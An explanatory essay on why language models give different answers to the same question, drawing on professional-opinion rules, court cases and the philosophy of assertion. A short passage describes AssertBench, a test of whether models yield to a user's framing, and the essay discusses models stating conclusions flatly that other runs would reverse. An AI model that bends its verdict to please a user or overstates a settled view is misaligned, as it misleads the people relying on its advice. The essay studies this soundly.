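# Varying AI Answers and the Professional's Single Considered Opinion

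## Why the same question can get different answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will often give a different answer when asked the same question again. For example, a lawyer might ask one hard legal question 20 times, in the same words and in a fresh conversation each time, and get 14 answers concluding that one party should win and six concluding that the other should. Repeating a question in this way is called resampling.

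The 14-to-6 split is an illustration from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), and real questions can split more evenly. One question in the study concerned a Colorado statute that closed certain criminal records to anyone who wanted them for direct advertising. Two law partners and the director of a recovery programme claimed that the statute violated their right to free speech. Over 20 identical requests, the conclusions split 12 to 8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 11 to 9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 10 to 10 for Google's Gemini 1.5. These models date from 2024, but their successors share the mechanism that causes the split.

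### How a model produces an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it processes everything so far (the question, plus whatever part of the answer already exists) and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

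*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Separate software, called the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, each of which starts a different action. The example changes only the temperature and keeps the tokens' scores the same.

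| Action | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The decoder chooses an action by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects "look up the order", one from 0.637 to 0.839 selects "escalate the case", and higher numbers select the remaining actions. More than a third of runs therefore choose something other than the most likely action, even though the customer and the model are the same.

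Chance enters at the draw. A standard model performs the same operations in the same order every time, so Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing the network as wandering down random paths of reasoning. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, so an engineer who fixes the generator's starting point (its "seed") and everything else can reproduce a run exactly. Doing so repeats the same draws without changing the probabilities.

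One changed token can change everything after it, since each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In answers to legal and medical questions, the analysis usually comes before the conclusion, so an early change can alter the conclusion. The probability *p* that an answer ends in favour of the State of Colorado is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end that way. Ordinary decoding never computes that sum, and adding up every text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of just 20 tokens. The simplest way to estimate *p* is to ask the question many times and count how often the answer favours the State.

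### Why answers still differ at temperature 0

A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. With no random draw, the same question should produce the same text. Yet Blair-Stanek and Van Durme got their split answers on the Colorado statute at temperature 0 and, for GPT-4o, with a fixed seed as well.

The clearest demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The lab's engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

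The root cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of its additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the explanation, assumed by many engineers, that the order varies because the thousands of cores in a graphics processor finish at unpredictable moments. It reports that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a processor, gave exactly the same result every time.

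To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, so the same question may be processed alongside different requests each time. The size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up its additions. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same account of how small numerical differences then spread from layer to layer and token to token. The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control who else is sending requests, so the outcome looks random to them.

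Drift of this size can change a token only where the two leading candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a very small Qwen model over 32,640 steps, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The leading token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%, and the gap between the top two scores was below 0.05 in every case. If changes occurred independently at that rate, about 61% of 500-token answers would contain at least one. In their test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the texts differed somewhere between the two conditions. Retraining the model to widen the gaps reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

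The effect can also disappear by chance. At one tested length of text, more than half of the steps showed some numerical disturbance, and at another none did. A hospital or law firm that tested a system on inputs of a single length could wrongly conclude that it would be perfectly repeatable on documents of other lengths.

Outsiders can only guess at the mix of causes in commercial models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme list the order in which numbers are added, slight differences in server hardware, and the splitting of work between machines whose load changes. Hydari and Iqbal add that a provider may update the model itself, in which case the second answer comes from a different system under the same name.

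This variation is not inevitable. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines that depended on batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. The fix made the model slower. A test job that had taken 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on that work for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

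Many users cannot set the temperature to 0. According to the 28 May 2026 release notes for Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets any temperature other than the default. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a similar error that gives the default of 1 as the only supported value. Above 0, random sampling and numerical drift both affect the answer, because drift also shifts the probabilities from which the decoder draws, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out.

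On the 14-to-6 question, a perfectly repeatable system would reach the same conclusion every time, but it could be the less frequent one, because choosing the most likely token at each step does not necessarily lead to the conclusion that most sampled texts reach. The person asking would also not learn how often sampling produces the other conclusion.

### Wording, reasons and conclusions

Two answers can differ in their wording alone, in their reasons, or in their conclusions. On the Colorado question, one answer might favour the State because the Constitution gives nobody a right to government-held data for commercial use, and another might favour it because the statute restricts speech no more than privacy requires. These two answers reach the same conclusion for different reasons. A third might favour the advertisers because the statute is too broad. Only the difference between the third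 answer and the first two is a verdict flip, meaning a change in the conclusion.

Most variation is harmless. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) asked five models each consumer health question ten times at temperature 0.2. Depending on the model and the question set, 76% to 99% of the answers had unique wording, yet an automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1. As Buskila notes, such scores run high even for texts that are not very alike, and two answers can share nearly all their content but differ on whether to take a drug. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), each answer is a single letter, so repeating a question shows only whether the conclusion changed.

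Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to the same arguments. A reader who checks one answer may therefore find no errors and still be unable to tell that the next answer would have reached the opposite conclusion.

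A verdict flip can have different causes. Sometimes the model lacks the information. If its training data held little about a rare drug, it may give one dose in one run and another in the next. Sometimes the question is ambiguous. "Can my landlord keep the deposit?" has different correct answers in different places, and the model may assume a different place in each run. Sometimes competent people disagree, as they did on every question in the legal collection, which comes entirely from US federal appeals cases in which one of the three judges dissented.

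The remedy depends on why the answers vary. Missing information calls for looking something up, an ambiguous question calls for asking for clarification, and real disagreement calls for explaining both sides. A 14 to 6 split doesn't show which of these is the cause. Disagreement among judges alone can't explain the legal splits, because the questions that split one model mostly did not split the others. Something specific to each model must also contribute.

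### Measuring the spread

Stability is the share of repeated answers that reach the most common conclusion. In the opening example, it is 14/20 = 70%. With two possible conclusions, it cannot fall below 50%.

Entropy, a measure from information theory, depends on the probability of every possible conclusion. If these probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, measured in bits. It is 0 when all the answers agree, 0.88 for a 70–30 split and 1 when two conclusions are equally likely. Entropy is most useful when there are many possible conclusions, as in diagnosis, because stability ignores how the minority answers are divided.

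The conflict rate is the chance that two people who ask the same question get opposite conclusions. If one conclusion has probability *p*, the chance that only the first person gets it is *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that only the second person gets it is the same, so the conflict rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*). In the example, where *p* = 0.7, the rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%.

| Split over 20 answers | Stability | Entropy (bits) | Conflict rate |
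|---|---|---|---|
| 20–0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 19–1 | 95% | 0.29 | 9.5% |
| 14–6 | 70% | 0.88 | 42% |
| 12–8 | 60% | 0.97 | 48% |
| 10–10 | 50% | 1 | 50% |

The conflict rate climbs quickly as stability falls. Even with a model that is 95% stable, nearly one pair of clients in ten would get contradictory advice. At 70% stability, the conflict rate is already most of the way to the 50% that a coin toss would give.

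All three numbers are estimates from a small sample of 20 answers. A count of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true share of about 48% to 85% at the 95% confidence level. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gives the minority answer 5% of the time will still return 20 identical conclusions in about 36% of such tests.

Stability also doesn't show that a conclusion is right, since a model can return the same wrong answer 20 times in a row. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme distinguish stability from confidence, which is how certain a model is that a particular answer is correct.

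### The single considered opinion

A patient or client who asks a doctor or lawyer for an opinion expects them to weigh the matter, reach one judgment, give it as their own and answer for it afterwards. The professional may revise that judgment when new facts turn up, and a colleague may disagree with it. Ideally, though, the advice should not change just because the person asks again.

When a model writes "the State should prevail," the sentence looks like a professional's considered opinion, and a person who asks once sees only that answer. Professional ethics developed its notions of honesty and assertion (saying that something is so and being answerable for whether it is) for people who hold one judgment at a time. Do those notions still hold for a model whose answers vary? If not, what must be true of the model, or of the people who run it, before it may state a conclusion flatly?

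## What professional rules require of an opinion

The main US rule on legal advice is Rule 2.1 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that the American Bar Association (ABA) writes and the states adopt. It requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". According to Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025), the text is essentially unchanged since the ABA adopted it in 1983. Nebraska uses the same words, and the comment in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-502.1. Advisor* adds that clients have a right to "straightforward advice expressing the lawyer's honest assessment". The lawyer may soften bad news to keep up the client's morale, but only as far as honesty permits.

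The rule doesn't require certainty. A lawyer who thinks that the State has a slightly better case on the Colorado statute can say so, and a colleague can honestly disagree. But the phrase "the lawyer's honest assessment" implies that the lawyer has one. The rule doesn't cover an adviser whose assessment would be different if the client asked again an hour later.

Medical codes impose similar duties in general terms. The American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics require physicians to be honest in all professional interactions. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them to recognise and work within the limits of their competence. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can meet both duties by saying so. The rules for expert witnesses, who are often doctors, specify in much more detail what an opinion must contain.

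### Expert reports in the English courts

When a civil court in England or Wales needs specialist evidence, for example on whether a car crash caused a whiplash injury, the expert's report must follow the Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction 35. The opinion must be the expert's own independent work, uninfluenced by the pressures of litigation. The expert must consider all the material facts, including those that count against the conclusion, and must identify the literature the report relies on and the people who carried out any tests.

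Suppose a surgeon has to report as an expert on whether a delayed operation caused a patient's lasting weakness, and competent surgeons disagree about such cases. The report must summarise the range of opinion, then state the surgeon's own view, with reasons and any qualifications. A surgeon who can't reach a definite opinion, perhaps because the records are incomplete, must say so.

Experts may change their minds, but one who does so on a material matter after the report must tell all the parties without delay and, when appropriate, the court. The court can also direct opposing experts to meet, after which they sign a joint statement of what they agree on, where they differ and why. Any expert who significantly alters an opinion must add a note explaining the change.

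The expert must also verify the report with a statement of truth confirming that the opinions in it "represent my true and complete professional opinions". Anyone who makes a false statement in such a document without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court, but an expert does not run that risk by sincerely holding a view that the judge later rejects.

Practice Direction 35 requires an expert to disclose the range of opinion when experts differ, and to give notice after changing position. It makes no provision for an expert who, without knowing it, would reach the opposite conclusion on rereading the same file.

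### Tax opinions and commitment by degrees

Most professional rules let professionals choose their own words for doubt, but US tax lawyers have standard ones. A company planning a merger may want assurance that its shareholders will owe no tax, so it asks a law firm for a tax opinion, a written conclusion about how tax law applies to the deal. Corporate lawyers usually decide only whether they can give an opinion, while tax lawyers choose among levels of certainty, as the law firm Hunton's *Tax Opinions* (2023) explains.

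The strongest level is a "will" opinion, in which the lawyer concludes, for example, that a merger *will* be tax-free. If legal authority is missing or conflicting, or there is significant doubt for another reason, the lawyer can issue a "should" or "more likely than not" opinion. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, expect a lawyer who does this in an offering to investors to explain why a "will" opinion isn't possible and describe the degree of uncertainty. They expect a lawyer who can't reach any conclusion to say so, explain why, and discuss the possible outcomes and their risks. These expectations come from the SEC's *Legality and Tax Opinions in Registered Offerings* (2011), a bulletin of staff views that doesn't have the force of a rule.

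The staff also reject some ways of avoiding commitment. A lawyer can't describe the law without applying it to the transaction. The lawyer can't add that the discussion is "for informational purposes only" either, because investors are entitled to rely on it.

Practitioners often attach percentages to the levels, but their figures differ. The table compares figures from a tax procedure textbook, quoted in Federal Tax Procedure's *Thoughtful Article on the Meek and Aggressive Tax Practitioner* (2012), with the law firm Wood LLP's figures in *How Tax Opinions Help*.

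| Level | Federal Tax Procedure | Wood LLP |
|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 10% or better | 10–20% |
| Reasonable basis | 20–25% or better | about one in three |
| Realistic possibility of success | one in three or better | not listed |
| Substantial authority | perhaps 35–40% | about 40% |
| More likely than not | over 50% | over 50% |
| Should | not listed | about 60% |
| Probable | 70–80% | not listed |
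| Will | not listed | nearly certain |

The percentages estimate the chance that the tax treatment would survive a challenge on its merits. Audits are rare, but Wood LLP notes that the adviser must assume one will happen, so a client's low chance of being audited can't raise the grade.

An opinion's stated level of confidence must also rest on analysis. The Tax Adviser explains that, under US Treasury regulations, a tax return preparer who relies on the "more likely than not" standard must analyse the relevant facts and authorities. The preparer must then reasonably conclude in good faith, based on that analysis, that the position has a better than 50% chance of being upheld, so a guess of 51% would not qualify even if it proved right.

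Competent advisers can still disagree about the grade. Tax Notes Federal's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* (2019) accepts that one might say "more likely than not" where another says "should". Many firms have colleagues check an opinion before it goes out. In a survey of fellows of the American College of Tax Counsel, presented in the UNC Tax Summit's *Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2023), 70 of 76 respondents said their firm had a formal review policy, but only 34 of those had it in writing.

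The percentage in a "should" tax opinion estimates how likely a position is to win, while a 14-to-6 split in a model's answers shows how often the model reaches a conclusion. A lawyer could reread the same file 20 times and write "more likely than not" every time, even though the outcome is uncertain.

Grades can also prevent some verdict flips. Suppose an adviser's estimate of the State's chances varies between 48% and 53% from one reading to the next. The answer will sometimes flip if the adviser has to name a winner, but not if the adviser can write "close to even". If the estimate varies between 45% and 75%, the grade will change too. Grades help only when the adviser's estimates vary by less than the width of a grade.

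### What a stated opinion implies

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a reader may infer from the words "we believe." Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes. Before selling stock, it filed a document for investors stating that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the stock argued that the statement was false because the company was breaking the law.

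Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected that argument, reasoning that a sincere opinion that proves wrong is not a false statement of fact. She imagined a chief executive who says, "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available on the market." The statement is true even if a competitor has launched a sharper set without her knowing, because she does believe it. It would be false if she knew that her TVs came second. Anyone who states an opinion therefore affirms at least one fact, that they actually hold it.

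The Court also held that a sincere opinion can still mislead, because a reasonable investor may, depending on the context, take it to imply something about how the speaker formed it. For example, "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead investors if the company had consulted no lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. A more specific opinion implies a more careful check of the facts. An executive who says she believes there are 1.3 million TVs in the warehouse has presumably checked more carefully than one who says she believes there are enough to meet demand.

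The speaker doesn't have to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer questions it, the company can say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. The Court didn't decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

The ruling interprets section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable for misleading statements even if they didn't intend to deceive. It doesn't directly govern a doctor's or lawyer's advice to a client. But Kagan drew on the older common law of misrepresentation, under which an opinion can imply that the speaker knows facts that justify it, especially when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks. Patients and clients usually lack the special knowledge that their doctor or lawyer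 has.

Six lawyers out of seven is about the same proportion as 17 answers out of 20, so a company might argue that it needn't mention a model's three contrary answers. But in the Court's example, the company had heard the junior lawyer's doubt and could weigh it against the six approvals. Someone who asks a model once sees only one answer and has nothing to weigh it against. A reader who expects "we believe" to rest on a real inquiry would probably want to know that a second request could have produced the opposite belief.

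### The judge who tossed a coin

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a dispute by tossing a coin. They describe the dispute as a hard child custody case, but according to the record in the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. Shull* (2007), the parents disagreed only about who would get the preferred part of a holiday visitation period. Shull tossed the coin twice, in open court.

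Shull at first defended the toss. He said he wanted to encourage the parents to reach their own agreement and to show them that a decision from him would be as random as a coin toss. He added that neither parent had objected. He later conceded that he was wrong.

The court removed him from office. It said that tossing a coin suggests that "courts do not decide cases on their merits" and that they expose litigants to games of chance without regard to the evidence or the law. The court also relied on another case, in which Shull had twice made a woman without a lawyer, whom he knew to have a history of self-harm, lower her trousers in the courtroom to show a wound. It called his conduct in that hearing "even more egregious". It also considered complaints about his treatment of litigants in 2004. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a judge would lose office for a coin toss alone, though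 the court condemned the toss in its own right.

Shull's fault was deciding by coin toss. The result itself may have been defensible, since a careful judge might well have given either parent the better part of the holiday. But a court hearing exists so that the evidence can affect the result, and nothing either parent said could have changed the odds of a coin toss.

The comparison with models is weaker on this point because a model's probabilities depend on the question, and a strong new fact favouring one side would normally shift them. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, the choice between two soundly reasoned answers was left to chance, whereas Shull used a coin instead of reasoning.

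The comparison is stronger where the split is close to even. If a model's answers split 10 to 10, the facts and arguments don't settle the question, and chance determines which conclusion a particular person receives. Two families in identical circumstances could get opposite results with no reason for the difference.

Shull's openness about the coin didn't excuse him, and neither did the parents' failure to object, because a judge has to decide on the evidence. An adviser's position is different because the client makes the decision. A lawyer gives candid advice by telling a client that the case could go either way, but not by privately tossing a coin and reporting "you will win."

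### Which demands need a single stable answer

The rules and cases above require five things of a professional who gives an opinion: sincerity, a basis in inquiry, independence, disclosure of doubt and alternatives, and accountability. These requirements differ in how stable they require the opinion to be.

Professionals can reach different opinions that each have a basis in inquiry. The seven lawyers in the Supreme Court's example studied the same practice and disagreed, and all seven could have had good grounds. An opinion lacks a basis in inquiry if the inquiry could not have changed it, as with Shull's coin. Inquiry also limits how strong a conclusion may be. If the analysis leaves the two sides nearly level, it supports "close to even" but not a flat "the State should prevail".

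Independence doesn't require stability. A model whose answers split 14 to 6 would still be independent if the split were the same whoever was asking. A model that always sided with the user would not be independent, even though its behavior was stable. Variation does make it easier for someone with a stake in the outcome to choose the answer. If the conclusion a lawyer wants comes up 30% of the time, the lawyer has an 83% chance of seeing it at least once in five attempts. A reader who receives only that answer can't tell that the lawyer discarded others. Litigants can shop for human experts too, but each new expert charges a fee and has to vouch for the opinion.

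A source whose answers vary can also satisfy the demand for disclosure, as long as somebody reports the variation. The stated degree of doubt must then be stable. If an adviser calls a case nearly certain in one conversation and close to even in the next, with no new information, at least one of the descriptions is wrong. The range of opinion that Practice Direction 35 requires consists of the views that competent professionals hold. Finding it takes knowledge of the field, and the variation in a model's own answers is no substitute.

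Sincerity requires a single view, though only at the moment of speaking. Professionals may revise their opinions, and Practice Direction 35 provides for this. But if an expert would sign the opposite report tomorrow after rereading the same file, it would be hard to accept today's report as the expert's "true and complete" opinion, because the expert seems to have no settled view. Human professionals sometimes fail this test too. Whether a model has a view that its sentences could match, and if not, whose opinion they express, depends on what it takes to make an assertion.

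A person can answer for an opinion only if its text is fixed and they will stand behind it. An English expert's statement of truth covers one particular report. In a US securities offering, a lawyer who gives a tax opinion must consent to being named, and the SEC staff consider it inappropriate for that lawyer to deny being an expert. A lawyer who checks a model's draft, comes to agree with it and signs it can meet both requirements, even if the model would have written something different on another attempt. If the client asks the model directly, no professional has adopted the answer, so there is nobody to perform the duty to give notice of a changed opinion. A client who asks again in a new conversation and gets the opposite conclusion will receive no note explaining the change, because the model has no record there of its first answer.

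## Who stands behind a sampled answer: the philosophical arguments

A lawyer who signs an opinion is the person giving it. When a model writes "the State should prevail" in reply to a client, nobody has signed the answer, and another client may get the opposite one. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has stated anything in that reply, in large part because they differ on what a statement requires.

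### What an assertion asks of the speaker

Assertions are usually declarative sentences, but not every declarative sentence someone utters is an assertion. A student who reads "the side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet hasn't asserted that the gate is closed. The entry on assertion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates surface features, such as sentence form, from the deeper properties that make an utterance an assertion. It also separates normative accounts, which treat rules as essential to the practice, from descriptive accounts, which don't.

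The best-known rule for assertion is the knowledge norm, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defended in 2000. It allows you to assert something only if you know it. The belief norm is looser and requires only that you believe what you assert. A sentence that breaks either rule can still be an assertion. Liars break the belief norm, and we can blame them for it because they did assert something.

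Part of the evidence for these rules comes from a puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without my noticing, yet nobody can sensibly say it. A natural explanation is that someone who says "it is raining" presents themselves as believing it, and the rest of the sentence takes that back. "It's raining but I don't know it" sounds just as odd, and defenders of the knowledge norm cite this as evidence for it.

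Other philosophers define assertion by the commitment the speaker makes. Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting something to signing a contract. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, divides this commitment into two parts. One is accountability, meaning that other people may criticise you if the claim turns out to be false, and your reputation as an informant may suffer. The other is a duty to respond to fair challenges by defending the claim or taking it back. If you say "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" and someone asks whether it's true, you can reply that you don't know. That reply is harder to give if you said "Luca kissed Mara".

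These accounts treat a 14-to-6 split differently. The knowledge norm rules out a flat answer on the Colorado question. But it would also stop a human lawyer from saying flatly that the State should prevail in a case that divided the judges, so it is too strict to show what is wrong with variation in particular. Under the commitment account, the question is whether anyone is liable for the answer and ready to defend it. Variation seems most problematic under the belief norm, because it's hard to see what the model, or anyone else, believes.

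### The argument from variance

A critic of machine advice could put the complaint in four steps:

1. A sincere assertion expresses a judgment that the speaker holds.
2. A speaker who holds a judgment keeps it until something new comes in, such as a fact, an argument or a correction.
3. When someone puts the same question to a model in a fresh conversation, the conclusion sometimes changes although nothing new has come in.
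4. So, on those questions, the model's answer is not a sincere assertion.

The argument is that the model has no view for its sentence to express or misrepresent. This is not a charge of lying, because a liar has a view and states something else.

The argument's force depends on how the answers split. If 20 answers split 10 to 10, it is hard to point to any judgment that they express. If they split 19 to 1, the one stray answer hardly shows that the other 19 express nothing, just as a slip of the tongue doesn't show that a person has no opinions. The argument needs a threshold between these cases and doesn't supply one. Each of its premises is also open to dispute.

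### How settled a speaker has to be

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue that people can properly state things flatly on weak grounds. They describe the opposing view, that assertion demands knowledge or something close to it, as a near consensus. They accept the rule that you should say what you believe, but they think belief itself can rest on weak grounds. If they are right, the judgment behind an assertion may not need to be very firm.

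Mandelkern and Dorst argue from ordinary conversations. Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food for dinner, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. Asked what John will bring, he says, "He'll bring Indian", and nobody would find this strange. In another example, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Mandelkern and Dorst think "It'll be Claire" is a fine answer to "Who will win?", although her chance is only one in four. They explain such cases as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, since "Somebody will win" is safer than "It'll be Claire" but tells the listener nothing useful.

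An opponent can reply that these are predictions or guesses, and that genuine assertions must meet a stricter standard. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that nobody has found a way to separate the two without assuming the strict rule in advance. Another objection is that a listener can always reply, "You don't know that!" They point out that a listener could say the same about "My car is parked around the block", since someone may have towed it, and few people think that makes the statement improper.

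If a model favours the State in 14 of 20 conversations, this standard can excuse those 14 answers as expressions of weak belief, but it counts against the other six. Liam is uncertain about the dinner, yet he would say "Indian" every time Mark asked. Mandelkern and Dorst remark how much weirder it would be for him to say "He'll bring Chinese", and the model does the equivalent in those six conversations.

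There is also a question about whether 70% measures belief at all. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose that the strength of a model's belief depends on the probabilities it assigns to the next token. For a short factual answer, that gives one number. For an answer that comes after a page of analysis, the number depends on the page. The overall probability of a conclusion in favour of the State is an average over every analysis *r* that the model might write first:

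*p* = Σᵣ P(*r*) × P(State | *r*)

Suppose 71% of the analyses lean towards the State and make a conclusion in its favour 98% likely, while the other 29% lean the opposite way and make it 2% likely. Then *p* = 0.71 × 0.98 + 0.29 × 0.02, or about 70%. That figure appears in no single conversation, because within each one the conclusion looks either nearly certain or nearly ruled out. Someone who wants to say what the model believes has to choose between 98%, 2% and 70%, and that choice determines whether an unhedged answer overstates the belief.

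Mandelkern and Dorst also think that the standard for assertion varies with context and tends to be low in talk about the future, where everyone knows that certainty is rare. "You'll win on appeal" is about the future, but a client who pays for advice has reason to expect more than Liam's listeners do. So even if they are right about dinner, it doesn't follow that a lawyer may speak as loosely about an appeal.

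### Whether a judgment has to last

The premise that a judgment persists until something new comes in is plausible only if "something new" can include further thinking. A lawyer may reread the Colorado file, find the privacy argument stronger than she did last week, and change her mind without learning any new facts. That would not make her earlier opinion insincere.

If new reasoning can justify a change of opinion, a defender of the model can argue that every sampled answer contains some, in the analysis before its conclusion. On this view, sampling is part of the deliberation. The legal expert who read contradictory pairs of answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that the same arguments were given different weight, which can also happen when one person reads carefully twice.

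The comparison is weak in one respect, because a lawyer who changes her mind remembers her old view and can explain why she left it. A model in a second conversation has no access to the first, so it isn't revising anything. It is more like a lawyer who loses her memory each night and works up the file again each morning. If she gave opposite opinions on Tuesday and Wednesday, both would be sincere, but her clients would still have a grievance, because they would reasonably take each opinion to be more settled than it was. If that is right, the argument from variance is correct that there is a fault but wrong about what it is. The fault lies in what listeners will infer from an unqualified answer. The U.S. Supreme Court has reasoned similarly about opinions that are sincere but still mislead.

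The premise also has the opposite problem, because an answer can persist for the wrong reasons. A provider could fix the seed and control the batches so that the Colorado question always produced the same text. This would defeat the argument, since no conclusion would ever change, but the model would weigh the case as before. So repeating an answer can't be what makes it a held judgment. At most, variation reveals the lack of a settled judgment, a lack that a repeatable system would hide.

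Rules about coherence also raise the question of whether two conflicting answers belong to the same moment. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the rules for beliefs held at one time, which must not contradict each other, from the rules for changing beliefs over time. A model's stored parameters don't change between one client's request and the next. If the answers express beliefs of the model as a standing system, they look like contradictory beliefs held at the same time, which is a more serious charge than changing one's mind.

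The charge of incoherence applies only if the model has beliefs, since without them it would be neither coherent nor incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state counts as a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who imagines it has not. The standard for the internal states of a model trained only to predict text is whether they match the text, so on this argument they aren't beliefs, even when they represent the world accurately. Further training in which people reward truthful answers can change that standard, and the states can then become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the states represent something, which other philosophers deny.

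Not everything new in a conversation should change a judgment. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tests this with facts that have supporting evidence. Each fact appears in two prompts, one in which the user claims it is correct and one in which the user claims it is incorrect. The user's bare denial might be slight evidence if the user is knowledgeable, but it gives no reason. A model whose agreement depended on the user's framing would not hold its judgment firmly, even if it gave the same verdict every time it received the identical prompt.

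### One model or many speakers

The critic also assumes that the same speaker answers both times. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds undermine this assumption with their description of a model in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In a game of 20 questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model answers without having settled on an object. When the other player gives up and asks what it was, the model names something that fits its earlier answers, and regenerating that reply can produce a different object that fits just as well. They picture the model as maintaining many possible characters at once, which the conversation gradually narrows down.

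For the Colorado question, this means that no verdict exists when the client presses Enter. As the model generates tokens, the analysis begins to favor one conclusion, and by the end the text states it. From then on the conversation has something that resembles a position, and if the client asks for reasons, the replies will usually support it. Another conversation will support the opposite conclusion just as fluently.

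If each conversation is a separate speaker, conflicting answers from two conversations are an ordinary disagreement between two advisers, not a change of mind. Marsili's account of commitment fits this speaker only in part. The speaker can defend or retract an answer when challenged, but once the conversation ends, nobody is left to criticise and there is no reputation to damage.

The move also shifts the problem to whoever provides the answers. If a law firm sends each inquiry to one of 20 associates at random, 14 of whom favour the State, a client who came for the firm's opinion gets a random associate's opinion under the firm's name, even though every associate is sincere. The fault lies with whoever runs the allocation and lets clients believe they are getting the firm's opinion. For a model, that would be the developer, or the hospital or firm that offers it to the public.

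### Whether a model can assert at all

All of this assumes that a model's sentences can be assertions. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two conditions for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that they serve to describe how things are, and those who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the descriptive condition. A model trained to give correct answers, or to stay within supplied sources, may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still can't be sanctioned.

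Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that sanction, on this account, requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can track how reliable and consistent a chatbot is, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape them during training. They deny that losing credibility matters to a chatbot. For it to matter, the chatbot would probably need consciousness or some concern for itself or its surroundings.

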